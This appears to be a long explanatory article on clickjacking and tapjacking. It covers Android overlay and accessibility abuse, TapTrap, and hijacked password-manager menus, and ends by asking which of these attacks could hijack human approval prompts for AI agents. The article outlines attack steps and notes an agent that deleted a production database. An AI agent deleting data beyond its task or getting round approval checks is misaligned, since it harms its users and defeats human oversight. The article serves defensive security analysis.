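After the research attracted press coverage, Google said it had updated Play Protect, its malware scanner, to block such apps, and that Android 8 would include further protections. Android 7.1.2 already had a partial fix, which hid overlays while an app's ordinary permissions were on the screen. But according to the project's website, the fix didn't cover the settings for overlays and accessibility, the two permissions the attack depended on.

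### How Android has changed overlays

Android 8 introduced a new type of overlay window. *Alert Windows behavioral changes*, Ogunwale's change to Android's source code, places it above other apps' windows but below critical system windows. Apps built for Android 8 had to use the new type, while older apps could keep using the old ones. The change helped protect parts of the system's interface, but an overlay could still cover a bank's payment dialog because that is an ordinary app window.

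Attackers had also returned to using toasts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that an app could use a toast as a custom overlay without the overlay permission, a flaw that Google disclosed in its September 2017 security bulletin. The Cloak and Dagger researchers had found the same flaw, and reported that on Android 6.0.1 their attack could start without any permissions if it tricked the user into two more taps.

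In *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, Kalysch, Bove and Müller tried earlier attacks again, this time on Android 8 and 8.1. The keyboard-recording attack no longer worked, but stealing passwords with both permissions still did. They also found that 99.25% of the 1,100 most downloaded apps were vulnerable to their own attacks, which needed an active accessibility service. They reported seven bugs between December 2017 and March 2018. Google marked three "won't fix" and gave the other four low priority.

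Since Android 10, a system window can hide all other apps' overlays while it is on screen. This closely resembles the first rule Fratantonio and colleagues proposed, and it has the weakness they predicted. Zhou and colleagues, who included Qian from the earlier team, examined eight commercial versions of Android 10 to 13 from five phone makers. They found 49 system windows that should have had this protection but didn't. The makers had confirmed 15 of these by publication.

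Zhou and colleagues looked especially for windows that a malicious app can open in one step. Users who have to go through other menus to reach a window are more likely to know what it is for. In an earlier flaw, a malicious app could directly open the dialog that asks whether a Bluetooth device may read the phone's contacts, then cover it so that the user couldn't tell it was there.

### How Android has restricted the permissions

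| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Android 11 | Requests for the overlay permission open a general settings screen, where the person has to find the app |
| Android 13 | Sideloaded apps can't get accessibility access until the person lifts a restriction |
| Android 15 | The same restriction covers the overlay permission |
| Android 17 Beta 2 | With Advanced Protection on, only accessibility tools can use the accessibility service |

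Before Android 11, an app could send the user straight to its own overlay switch. Android 11 added a step, which Google says makes the grant "more intentional" and which also gives an attacker one more tap to hijack. Some apps still receive the permission automatically when they request it, including apps that screen phone calls and apps that are recording the screen, unless the user has refused the latter.

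Sideloaded apps are apps installed from outside an app store, for example through a browser or a messaging app. Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024) explains that Android identified them by how they were installed, and exempted any app installed through the interface designed for app stores. Malware could avoid the restriction by using that interface. According to Android Authority, Google has worked on a stricter check that also depends on whether the installer is trustworthy.

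The restriction also depends on the user's judgement, because the user can lift it from the app's information page. An attacker who can't hijack the user's taps can still persuade them to do this. Google lists an app that insists on a settings change as a sign of a scam.

Advanced Protection is stricter because it removes that choice. In the Android 17 beta, it blocked accessibility access for every app that wasn't an accessibility tool and revoked access that people had already granted, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*. But it protects only people who turn it on, and it disables some legitimate automation apps and launchers.

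Google also limits accessibility access through Play Store rules. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* says that only tools built mainly for people with disabilities count as accessibility tools. Other apps must explain why they need access and obtain consent. Since 28 January 2026, the rules have explicitly banned these other apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. They can still use it to follow fixed rules that a person has written. One reason Google (2025) gave for the ban was that such apps could act "without the user's knowledge or consent". The ban would cover a general-purpose AI agent that operated other apps through the accessibility service, but Play Store rules don't apply to sideloaded apps.

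### Banking malware

Banking malware can now draw overlays without the overlay permission. *Android Accessibility Service Abuse*, an undated security handbook, describes a method used by several malware families, including PlayPraetor, SpyNote and ToxicPanda. The malware persuades the victim to turn on an accessibility service, then covers other apps with a type of overlay reserved for such services. This reverses the order of Cloak and Dagger, which used overlays to gain accessibility access.

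Restricting the overlay permission therefore doesn't stop these attacks, and accessibility access is the more important permission to protect. *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services* (Paganini, 2026) describes the Android 17 change as an attempt to stop malware from using accessibility services to spy on people, steal data or control their devices. That suggests the abuse was still a concern in 2026, but neither source measures how common it is. It is also unclear how much of this malware still needs overlays, since an accessibility service can read most of the screen and press buttons without them.

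## Obscured-touch filtering and the attacks it misses

An app can't detect the windows that other apps have placed over it, but Android can, and it marks a tap that passed through such a window before reaching its target as an obscured touch. A payment app can ignore taps with this mark. Android has since added other defences, but until late 2025 they all depended on whether something was on top of the app.

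### What Android marks

Suppose a bank's app shows the $12 payment to Green Street Books and somebody taps Pay. Android marks the tap as obscured if four things are true:

1. Another window lies above the one that receives the tap.
2. That window belongs to a different app.
3. It counts as visible.
4. It covers the exact point that the person touched.

If the first three are true but the other window covers part of the bank's window and not the spot tapped, Android marks the tap as partly obscured instead. The two marks are called `FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED` and `FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED`.

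Rufino explains in *Adjust docs around obscured flags and filter touches API*, a correction to Android's documentation, that Android applies only one of the two flags to a tap, even though their names suggest that a fully obscured tap would carry both. An app that checks only for partly obscured taps will therefore accept a tap that passed through an image covering the Pay button, so it has to check for both flags.

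Under the third condition, Android ignores a window that is fully transparent and lets taps through, since it hides and intercepts nothing. But a fully transparent window that catches taps counts as obscuring. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of Android's source code, this is because such a window can intercept some taps and so change the effect of the user's actions.

The test also works only if Android checks every layer on the screen. *Include color layers in input list to fix tapjacking vulnerability* (Yang, 2024) added plain colour layers to the list that Android uses to work out what covers what. Leaving them out had made a tapjacking attack possible.

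When Brown introduced the first mark in *Add support for secure views*, it applied to taps whose target was "partly or wholly" obscured by another visible window. As screen layouts became more complex and windows overlapped more often, Google narrowed the mark to taps where the touched point itself is obscured. Google acknowledges in *Add new MotionEvent flag for partially obscured windows* that the narrower mark doesn't stop an attacker from covering a dialog's text to make a dangerous request look innocent. It added the second mark to fill that gap, but only for system dialogs, and hid it from other developers.

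*Betrayed by the Android UI* (Fratantonio, 2019) pointed out that the public documentation kept the old, broader definition of FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED. A developer who trusted it would have believed that the filter protected a dialog's text as well as its buttons. Google's programmers knew the definition was wrong, and their comment on the hidden flag, FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED, read "Unlike FLAG_WINDOW_IS_OBSCURED, this is actually true." Chrome was already using the hidden flag through a workaround when Vishniakou, in *Expose FLAG_WINDOW_IS_PARTIALLY_OBSCURED*, made it available to all developers, starting with Android 10.

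### The filter that developers have to turn on

The marks don't block anything by themselves. To protect a button, its developer has to turn on `filterTouchesWhenObscured`, which is off by default and makes Android discard obscured touches before they reach the button. It doesn't discard partly obscured touches. Google tells developers to write their own check for those and warns that Android has no default protection against them.

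On Android 16, turning on the filter often also marks the button as sensitive, which stops accessibility services from reading or pressing it unless they declare themselves to be accessibility tools. Because of this exemption, an independent screen reader can still read out the amount. Cloak and Dagger proposed a similar flag for sensitive widgets in 2017.

A discarded tap can make an app seem broken. Android's Settings app dealt with this by displaying a message that it couldn't verify the response because another app was obscuring the permission request. On Android 6, a bug prevented people from granting any permissions while running Twilight, an app that tints the screen.

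App makers therefore had some reason to hesitate, and in 2019 many did. Fratantonio listed Gmail, Google Authenticator, Signal, WhatsApp and Chrome among the apps still open to tapjacking. Twitter had no plans to fix the problem because of the effect on users, and Facebook called it an accepted risk. Signal replied that it could do nothing without an effective mitigation. These replies predate Android 12, so they help explain why an optional defence spreads slowly but are weaker evidence of how many apps are exposed now.

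### Untrusted touches

Since Android 12, the system itself blocks a tap that passes through another app's window in a way Android considers unsafe, even if the app underneath never asked for protection. Google's *Behavior changes* calls these taps untrusted touches. The rule applies to all apps, including those built for older versions of Android.

There are exceptions to the rule. Taps can pass through an app's own windows, windows that the system trusts, and windows that are invisible or fully transparent. They can also pass through overlays drawn with the overlay permission if the combined opacity doesn't exceed a limit, which is 0.8 by default on a scale from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (solid).

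Overlapping windows add up, although not by simple addition. If two overlays each have an opacity of 0.6, each lets through 40% of what is behind it, so their combined opacity is:

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84

Android would allow a tap through either overlay alone but block one that went through both.

An overlay with an opacity of 0.8 can still hide a dialog fairly well. On a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white, black text under a white overlay at that opacity appears as a light grey of 204. If the attacker prints black words on the same overlay, they appear at 51 or darker. A user reading the attacker's words might not notice the grey text behind them, though someone looking for the bank's dialog could find it.

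Google later weakened the rule for overlays that are too opaque but are meant to let taps through. Blocking those taps had broken some legitimate overlay apps, and a phone maker had complained. Android now lowers such an overlay's opacity to 0.8 and lets the taps pass, as Rufino explains in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*. The combined opacity of several stacked overlays can still exceed the limit. But if an attacker covers the bank's dialog with a single solid picture, Android now lets the tap through by default and protects the user only by making the dialog faintly visible.

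The older filter is stricter. It treats a tap through an overlay at 0.8 opacity as obscured and discards it, so developers still have a reason to turn it on for controls such as a Pay button.

The 0.8 allowance covers only windows drawn with the overlay permission, so it doesn't help attackers who use toasts. Attackers had also found that an app could queue a burst of toasts while it was open, which would keep appearing after the person switched to another app. Google says Android 12 also fully stopped this.

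### Hiding overlays

Android 12 also let ordinary apps hide other apps' overlays while a particular screen is showing, which only system apps could do before. An app declares the `HIDE_OVERLAY_WINDOWS` permission in its manifest and then asks Android to hide the overlays. OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0105*, a sample app for security testers, uses this to protect a whole screen, whereas the filter protects individual elements.

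Android doesn't hide overlays everywhere because they would stop being useful. Zhou and colleagues found 66 windows in Android 12's system apps that hide overlays. They noted that overlays would become "almost unusable" if every system window did so. Hiding them makes more sense for a payment dialog, which is on the screen for only a few seconds.

| Defence | What triggers it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
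| Obscured mark | Another app's visible window covers the touched point | Yes, but the app has to act on it |
| Partly obscured mark | Another app's visible window covers a different part of the target window | Yes, but the app has to act on it |
| Touch filter | A tap with the obscured mark | No, the developer turns it on |
| Untrusted-touch blocking | A tap passes through another app's window and no exception applies | Yes, since Android 12 |
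| Hiding overlays | A screen that has requested it is showing | No, the app needs the permission and has to ask |

### A covered explanation and an uncovered button

"Cloak and Dagger" uses the term context hiding for covering a warning but not its button. An attacker could do this to the bank's dialog by placing four overlays around the Pay button, one on each side. Together, the overlays would show a form that reads "Pay $1 to Riverside Animal Shelter", with the bank's real Pay button in the gap.

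The tap on Pay doesn't pass through any of the four overlays, so Android doesn't flag it as obscured and the filter lets it through. Untrusted-touch blocking doesn't apply either, so the overlays can be completely opaque. Display integrity has failed because the person can't see the payee or the amount, but the bank's app receives no sign of this except the partially obscured flag.

That mark is hard to use because it doesn't include the size or position of the covering window. If a chat bubble is floating in the corner of the screen, every tap on the bank's full-screen window gets the same mark as a tap made while the strip hides the $12. The bank can only accept both taps or reject both. An earlier version of Google's guide warned that the check could interfere with harmless apps, and that in some cases developers couldn't introduce it for that reason.

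Hiding overlays avoids this choice. The chat bubble and the false form both disappear while the person reads the payment dialog. For a bank that can require Android 12, hiding overlays is the better defence against context hiding, with the filter as a second layer.

It doesn't cover every way of surrounding a button, though. In what Google calls an activity sandwich, a malicious app opens a screen from the victim's app and then opens one of its own on top, leaving part of the victim's screen showing. The top layer is an ordinary app screen, so the attacker doesn't need the overlay permission. Google advises checking for partly obscured taps and preventing other apps from opening screens they don't need to open.

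### TapTrap

In 2019, Fratantonio thought that hiding overlays was enough to prevent clickjacking on Android, although only system apps could hide them at the time. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use overlays.

TapTrap uses the animations that play when one screen replaces another. Android lets an app open another app's screen, or a system prompt, and choose how it arrives, for example by sliding or fading in. The attack works like this:

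1. The person installs and opens a game that has no permissions.
2. The game opens a genuine prompt, such as a request to use the camera, with an animation that keeps it almost completely transparent.
3. The prompt is now the front window and receives all taps, but the person still sees the game behind it.
4. The game draws a target at the position of the prompt's "Allow" button, and the person taps it.

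In the researchers' own game, players tapped small bugs for points. The researchers could place the bugs wherever they needed a tap, according to *TapTrap!* (2025) by TU Wien Informatics, part of the university where most of the team worked.

The web equivalent is a transparent frame over a decoy button. Android's defences didn't catch this attack because nothing lies above the prompt. The tap fails the first of the four conditions, so it gets neither mark. It reaches the prompt without passing through another window, so there is no untrusted touch to block, and there are no overlays to hide. Even with all of these defences on and working correctly, the person would be unable to see the dialog.

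A confirmation dialog must be visible, and it can fail to be because another window covers it or because its own window is transparent. Browser developers had allowed for transparency on the web, where the visibility check in Intersection Observer version 2 fails an element that is even slightly transparent. Android measured the opacity of an overlay to decide whether a tap could pass through it, but didn't check whether the window that received the tap was visible.

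### How many apps and people TapTrap could affect

Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from the Play Store and found that 76.3% had at least one screen open to the attack. That screen could be a payment dialog or a page of help text. The figure therefore shows that developers of these apps hadn't happened to block the attack by other means, but not how many of the apps had something worth attacking.

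Beer and colleagues also looked for apps that were already using the attack. Android was supposed to limit these animations to three seconds, but they found 61 that got around the limit. They also scored animations by how suspicious they looked, and 28 apps had at least one that scored 50 or more, according to their appendix. None of this turned out to be evidence of an attack. The search covered only the Play Store, so it can't rule out malware distributed elsewhere.

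Twenty people then tried the bug game, and each missed at least one version of the attack. That count includes anyone who spotted every version but one, so it shows only that nobody in the group detected the attack reliably. As in the Cloak and Dagger study, the sample is too small to give a useful estimate for the public.

The one clue people get afterwards is an icon that recent versions of Android display in the status bar when an app uses the camera or microphone. TU Wien Informatics advises people to watch for it, but it may appear long after the tap that granted the permission. Beer and colleagues found that the attack could also erase the phone, which would leave the user no time to react.

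### Browsers and websites

A malicious app can also use TapTrap against a website. The demonstration video in the *TapTrap* repository shows a game that secretly opens a browser and tricks the player into giving a malicious website access to the camera. The site gets the permission through the browser, so the game doesn't need to request camera access itself.

The browser opens the page in its own window, so there is no frame for a framing restriction to block. A visibility check inside the page wouldn't help much either, because in this attack Android makes the whole browser window transparent from outside the page.

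The research led to two CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of security flaws), both for browsers. They involve Custom Tabs, a feature that lets an Android app open a web page in the user's browser with an animation the app chooses. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome 135 and Mozilla in Firefox 136. By July 2025, GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had also fixed it, but standard Android had not. In the meantime, TU Wien Informatics suggested that worried users turn off animations in the accessibility settings.

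### Google's fix for Android

In December 2025, Google patched two relevant flaws in Android 13 to 16, CVE-2025-48621 and CVE-2025-48639, both rated high severity in its *Android Security Bulletin* (2025). The published descriptions don't mention TapTrap by name, but both flaws are in the code that handles transitions between screens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025) describes the second as a way to make somebody grant permissions unknowingly. In the same record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation as of 9 December.

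For the first flaw, OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, links to two changes in Android's code. In one, *Cut max duration for default transition to 1500*, Wu (2025) halves the animation's maximum length from 3 seconds to 1.5 and gives tapjacking as the main reason. This leaves less time to catch a tap, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because somebody playing a fast game can easily tap within 1.5 seconds and the game can control when the prompt opens.

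The other change, Google's *When an opaque window has alpha &lt; 0.5*, deals with the cause by making Android check the opacity of the window that is about to receive the tap. If that window is supposed to be solid but its opacity is below 0.5, Android doesn't deliver the tap to it or to the window behind, so a player would find the game briefly unresponsive.

Suppose the camera prompt fades in evenly over 1.5 seconds. Taps do nothing for the first 0.75 seconds, and by the time the prompt accepts them, it is at least half visible. An attacker who holds the opacity at 0.01 gets no taps, but one who holds it at exactly 0.5 does, because the rule blocks only lower values. At that opacity, the prompt is clear enough that many people should notice something wrong. How many would notice in the middle of a game is an open question. Players in the falling-blocks experiment by Akhawe and colleagues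 clicked a button that was in plain view, which is a reason not to assume that everybody would notice.

The new rule is the closest Android has come to testing whether a dialog is visible, but it tests only opacity. It doesn't check whether the window is too small to read or partly off the screen. It also doesn't detect overlays, so the older defences are all still needed. For example, the rule doesn't stop an attacker who surrounds the Pay button with overlays, because the bank's own window stays fully opaque.

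A phone gets the fix only when its maker sends out the update. Phones with a security patch level of 1 December 2025 or later have the fix, and those that no longer receive updates remain exposed.

### New flaws in 2026

Similar faults have continued to appear. GCVE's *Improper Restriction of Rendered UI Layers or Frames* includes CVE-2026-0061, a June 2026 flaw in the Android code that tracks the state of each window. An attacker could use it to trick a user into accepting a permission through tapjacking. The entry lists exploitation as needing no user interaction, which is odd for an attack that tricks a user.

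In July 2026, Mozilla fixed CVE-2026-16397, a clickjacking flaw in Firefox for Android, in Firefox 153. The flaw affected WebExtensions, the part of the browser that runs add-ons. GCVE rates it as moderate, with a high loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which means an attacker could use it to change something but not to read private data. It's unclear from the short description whether the attack covered a prompt, made it transparent or swapped it in just before a tap, so it's also unclear which of Android's defences, if any, would have stopped it.

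## Who drew the prompt and who made the click

Security advisories use "clickjacking" loosely, for almost any case in which a click doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The cases below break different conditions for consent, so a defence against one can be useless against another:

| What happens | Condition that fails | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine prompt appears on a page that the attacker controls | Display integrity | A prompt that the browser draws, beyond the page's reach |
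| The attacker draws a counterfeit prompt | The prompt is genuine | Logins that work only on the real site |
| Software makes the click | Input authenticity | Ignoring clicks that a script created |

### Menus inside somebody else's page

A password manager stores logins, card numbers and addresses and fills them into web forms. Many are browser extensions. When somebody selects a form field, the extension adds a small menu to the page, and clicking an item in the menu makes the extension fill in the field.

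That menu works as a confirmation dialog. 1Password, a widely used password manager, never fills a form without the user's input, even when only one item matches. The company treats the decision to fill as its security boundary, and holds the user responsible for the item after that. An attacker who hijacks the click bypasses the user's only chance to refuse.

On 9 August 2025, the security researcher Marek Tóth presented an attack on these menus at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to DEF CON's *Browser Extension Clickjacking* (2025), Tóth used fake versions of the interruptions that people routinely click away, such as cookie banners and newsletter forms. In outline, the attack works like this:

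1. The attacker's page shows a cookie banner and also contains a form that the visitor can't see.
2. A script selects a field in the form, and the password manager adds its menu.
3. The script makes the menu transparent and lines it up with the banner's "Accept" button.
4. The visitor clicks "Accept". The click lands on the menu, the extension fills in the form, and the script reads the result.

The menu isn't in a frame, so framing restrictions don't apply. It is injected into the page's own Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal description of everything on the page. The page's scripts can edit the DOM, which gives the attacker more control than a frame would allow. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks*, an October 2025 notice from a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, explains that a script can make the menu invisible but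 still clickable.

CERT/CC concluded that no single party could eliminate the problem, and asked web developers, password-manager companies and users each to do their part. Developers can do less than that suggests, because a framing header on a bank's site has no effect when the attacker owns the page that hides the password manager's menu. The bank can still keep hostile scripts off its own pages, which matters for logins.

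### What one click could take

Tóth tested 11 password managers, including 1Password, Bitwarden, LastPass and Enpass, and found all of them vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Tóth as saying that one click anywhere on an attacker's website could expose card details, personal data and logins, including one-time codes.

How much a click really exposes depends on the product and on the kind of data. 1Password published a breakdown for its own extension:

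| What the menu offers | Where a hijacked click can fill it |
|---|---|
| Names and addresses | Any website, including the attacker's |
| Logins and one-time codes | Only websites that match the saved login |
| Passkeys | Only the website that the passkey belongs to |
| Card numbers | Nowhere, unless the person also accepts an alert drawn by the browser |

A passkey is a secret key that signs a login request for one site, so an attacker can steal at most a single-use signature this way. A one-time code expires after 30 seconds. Each click fills at most one item, and the rest of the person's data stays encrypted.

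To steal a login from 1Password, an attacker needs to run a hostile script on a site where the extension would offer that login. The company argues that somebody with that much control could do plenty of other damage anyway. This is only partly convincing because, by default, 1Password also offers a login saved for `auth.example.com` on other subdomains of `example.com`. A flaw in a neglected support forum could therefore expose the main account's password, which a script on the forum normally couldn't read. Users can prevent this with a stricter setting that requires an exact match.

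### How the vendors responded

Some companies tried to detect the hidden menu. LastPass announced a rule that would block filling when it found elements with zero opacity, which the most common variant of the trick uses, and acknowledged that other variants don't rely on opacity. LastPass has released many updates since, up to version 4.154.2 in June 2026 according to Mozilla's *LastPass Password Manager version history*, but a version number doesn't show which variants the extension now blocks.

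Announced fixes weren't always complete. In *Should I be worried about clickjacking?*, Tóth, posting as marektoth, reported that Bitwarden 2025.8.1 was still vulnerable and complained that Bitwarden had published information about fixed versions before Tóth had tested them. Tóth had contacted Enpass on 7 April, four months before the talk, and Enpass (2025) described an early patch followed by a complete fix.

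Detection also produces false alarms, as ClearClick did. The password company Delinea added protection in November 2025 against the attacks shown at DEF CON. Delinea's *3.11.9 Release Notes* (2025) also describe a broader warning that appears when any layer of the page covers the extension's interface. The company left this warning off by default because harmless changes to a site may trigger it.

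1Password built prototypes of several technical controls and decided that none was comprehensive. Attackers could get around many of the controls, and some of the controls broke legitimate sites. The company relied instead on a confirmation alert that the browser draws and a page can't hide or cover. This alert already appeared for card numbers. Version 8.11.7.2, which 1Password submitted to the browser stores on 20 August 2025, let people turn it on for other kinds of data.

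The alert adds a step every time. Some legitimate sites also block pop-up alerts, according to 1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts*. On those sites, the extension appears to do nothing until the person opens it from the browser's toolbar. This is annoying, but it's the right way to fail because the extension doesn't fill anything without confirmation.

A browser-drawn alert is a better defence than a detection rule, which has to cover every way of hiding a menu. But the alert appears straight after a click that the attacker has arranged, so it needs an activation delay to stop a double-click from answering it too. 1Password's default is also hard to defend. It doesn't show the alert for names and addresses unless the user turns it on, yet these are the items that a malicious site can collect without breaking into another site first. LastPass asks for confirmation before filling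 personal information by default, which is better provided that the page can't hide the confirmation.

It's unclear whether criminals have used the attack. USC Office of Cybersecurity's *Clickjacking password manager exploit* (2025) noted on 27 August that nobody had reported a real-world case, and 1Password had received no reports either. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the attack hasn't been used, because a victim would only see a cookie banner closing.

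### Prompts that a page can draw

A web page controls every pixel in its own part of the browser window. It can draw a fake camera prompt, Windows login box, or smaller browser window with its own address bar. If the real dialog appears entirely inside the page area, the page can copy it exactly, so even a user who looks closely can't see a difference.

A copy of a permission prompt can't grant permission. Clicking "Allow" in a fake camera prompt doesn't turn on the camera, because the prompt didn't come from the browser. The copy is useful only to an attacker who wants something it can collect, such as a password, a card number or a click on a link.

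Email programs have the same problem, since the body of an email can contain images, links and form fields. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano et al., 2026) describes a message that contains a fake copy of the email program's password prompt. In the surrounding text, the attacker claims that the connection has dropped and asks the reader to log in again. The form sends whatever the reader types to the attacker.

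Another of their examples is a fake scrollbar, which is a picture that links to the attacker's website. A reader who tries to scroll down to see the rest of the message opens that website instead. Veit and colleagues call this clickjacking, but it differs from UI redressing because no genuine interface receives the click. Any harm depends on what the website does next. The catalogue explains how such deceptions work but does not measure how many people fall for them, and some email programs may not display them as intended.

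### Prompts that overlap the address bar

A web page can't draw outside its own area, so it can't cover the browser's tabs, address bar or toolbar. This is why browsers attach some permission prompts to the address bar, with each prompt covering part of the bar and part of the page. A malicious page can't make a fake prompt overlap the bar, so it has to place the fake entirely below it.

The overlap helps only people who know to look for it, and few are likely to notice that a prompt sits slightly too low. A page that draws a whole fake browser window can also make its fake prompt overlap the fake address bar, so anyone who checks the fake window will see the expected overlap. In full-screen mode, the page covers the whole display and the real address bar is gone.

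It is easier to type important secrets in only one place than to judge each prompt by its looks. 1Password tells its users to enter their account password only in the pop-up that opens from the browser's toolbar, and never in a web page other than 1Password's own site.

The rule protects people from malicious pages but not from malicious extensions, which can have their own toolbar pop-ups. Edwards (2026), in *16 Malicious Firefox Extensions Steal Cryptocurrency Wallet Credentials*, reported extensions that copied the interfaces of the cryptocurrency wallets Rabby and OKX and collected private keys and recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that restores a wallet on another device, so anyone who has it can spend the money.

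Logins that work only on the real site are a stronger defence because they don't depend on what the person notices. A password manager compares the page's address with the one saved for the login, and even a perfect imitation of the bank's login page doesn't change the address. Passkeys are stronger still because the person has nothing to type. A recovery phrase has no such protection because it works wherever somebody enters it.

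In response to hidden-menu attacks, CERT/CC suggested that users consider disabling or limiting autofill, and LastPass listed turning it off as an option for people who want maximum control. 1Password replied that people without autofill copy passwords by hand, sometimes into a malicious site, and that for most users this is the greater risk. 1Password has an obvious interest in saying so, but it's probably right about logins. A hidden menu can steal a login only on a site that matches it, while a counterfeit page at any address can steal a password copied by hand. Autofill for names and addresses works on every site, so it gives no comparable protection and people lose little by limiting it.

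### Is a stolen password a stolen confirmation?

A counterfeit prompt that only collects a password is phishing, not a confirmation attack in the strict sense, because no software treats a click as agreement to an action. The person meant to type the password and was wrong only about who would receive it, so checks on visibility or timing won't stop the attack.

A stolen password becomes a problem for confirmation dialogs when a service accepts the password as proof of agreement. Suppose the payment service asks for a password before it sends the $12 to Green Street Books. An attacker who has collected the password can open the genuine dialog on another computer, read it carefully, type the password and press Pay. All six conditions hold, but for the attacker rather than the customer. The conditions assume that whoever sees the dialog has the right to answer it, and here the attacker doesn't.

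A stolen private key is worse. A cryptocurrency wallet can show its owner a confirmation dialog before it signs a transfer, but someone who has the key can sign with other software, so the owner never sees a dialog.

Doubtful cases can be classified by which program receives the click. If only the attacker's program receives it, nobody has confirmed anything yet. A click on a real Pay button below a forged payee and amount, however, still sends real money.

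### The browser's mark for genuine events

The browser gives each click event a property called `isTrusted`, which mostly records whether the browser generated the event. It is false for a click created by a script. Despite the name, a value of true doesn't necessarily mean that a person clicked.

van Kesteren (2016), in a discussion of the standard that defines the mark, observed that basically any event the browser sends out is trusted, including some that scripts cause. One example is the event that delivers a message from one window to another. nodejs.cn's *Event*, a copy of MDN's reference page, lists events that result from a script calling `focus()`, which moves the keyboard focus. The exception is `click()`, the command that lets a script press a button. The browser marks the resulting click as untrusted, so the mark says more about clicks than about most other events.

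An untrusted click still works. Pettay, in *[Bug 25365] About trusted="false" in two event orders* explained that existing websites rely on scripted clicks, at least to follow links. If a script running in the payment page clicks Pay, the button responds unless the page's developer has written code to check whether the click is trusted.

That check adds little inside an ordinary page, because a hostile script there could usually send the payment request without using the button. It matters more when a privileged program, such as a browser extension, responds to clicks in a page it doesn't control. The page can't run the extension's code directly, so a forged click may be the only way for a script there to trigger it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one AI agent's browser extension left out the check and so accepted clicks that other extensions had forged.

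Browsers use trusted events to decide when a page may do something intrusive. WHATWG's *User interaction*, part of the HTML standard, describes a state called transient activation. It begins when the browser receives certain types of trusted event, such as a key press, and lasts at most a few seconds. A page needs this state to open a pop-up window, so a script can't flood the screen with windows by clicking its own link.

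Transient activation shows only that someone interacted recently, not that they agreed to what follows. A click inside a framed advertisement activates the advertisement, every page that contains it, and any frames inside it that share its origin. The outer page could then open a pop-up, even though the visitor clicked on the advertisement. When a page uses the activation to open a window, the browser cancels it for every page and frame in the tab, so one click can't open several windows.

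A password manager can use the mark to ignore clicks forged by the page's script, but not to tell a hijacked click from a deliberate one. When Tóth's visitor clicks the cookie banner, the hidden menu receives a trusted click because a person pressed the mouse button.

### Software that clicks for somebody

The mark is also unreliable when software outside the page makes the click. A program that controls the computer's mouse sends its input through the operating system, and the browser turns that input into an ordinary trusted click.

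Browsers can't refuse all clicks that come from software, because some people need software to click for them. Under WHATWG's standard, browsers should let people activate buttons by keyboard or voice, and must produce a click event when they do. A click with no mouse movement before it may therefore reflect the decision of someone who pressed Enter or said "click Pay", even though a program delivered it.

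Some defences against clickjacking overlook these people. Pointer re-entry requires a pointer, and Yibelo's script against DoubleClickjacking waits for a mouse movement or the Tab key. A voice command might not provide any of these. A developer who adopts such a defence has to provide another way to unlock the button, and protect that too.

Malicious software can press buttons through the same accessibility features that assistive software uses. When an Android accessibility service presses a bank's Pay button, the bank can't tell from the tap alone whether the service is working for the customer or for a thief. A payment service can ask for a fingerprint or a touch on a hardware security key, which most software can't supply by itself. This is good evidence that a person was present, but the person may have been looking at a different request.

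## Which of these attacks carry over to agent approval prompts

Companies that make AI agents rely on people to keep the agents in check. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Every one of them used at least one of these methods:

| Method | Products that use it |
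|---|---|
| People set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open | 16 |
| People approve individual actions while the agent works | 15 |
| People write rules for the agent | 14 |

Fifteen products show approval prompts while the agent works. The other six depend on boundaries or rules chosen beforehand, and an attacker can target those choices where they are set by switches on a screen. The 2008 webcam game similarly attacked Flash's settings page instead of its pop-up dialog. A stolen click on a setting can also do more damage, because "always allow" covers every later action of the same kind, while "allow" covers only one. A July 2025 incident shows how much one setting can permit, although it involved a misconfiguration rather than a stolen click. According to Wang and colleagues, Replit's agent deleted a production database because its boundaries were too broad.

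The counts don't show how often a person answers. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. But *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that some products have an "auto" mode, in which a classifier judges risky actions so that fewer prompts reach the person. When the classifier lets an action through, the person sees no prompt, so an attacker has no click to hijack.

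### Where the prompt appears

Developers have put agent approval prompts in many places, and the place decides who else can draw there. The table below covers six:

- a web page, such as a control panel for the agent
- a panel that a browser extension opens beside the page
- the browser's own interface
- an operating-system dialog
- a terminal, the text window in which many coding agents run
- a second device, such as a phone

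"Protected" means the place itself blocks the attack. "Depends" means the place offers a defence, but whoever builds the prompt has to use it. "Exposed" means the place offers no defence, so protection has to come from somewhere else. These marks are inferences from how each place works and from attacks on older dialogs, not results of tests on agent products.

| Place | Attacker | Genuine prompt | Display | Pointer | Timing | Input from a person |
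|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Another web page | Exposed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Extension's panel | A web page or another extension | Exposed | Protected | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Browser's own interface | A web page or an extension | Exposed | Protected | Depends | Depends | Protected |
| Operating-system dialog | Another app | Exposed | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
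| Terminal | The agent's own output and commands | Exposed | Exposed | No pointer | Depends | Exposed |
| Second device | A program on the first device | Depends | Protected | Protected | Depends | Protected |

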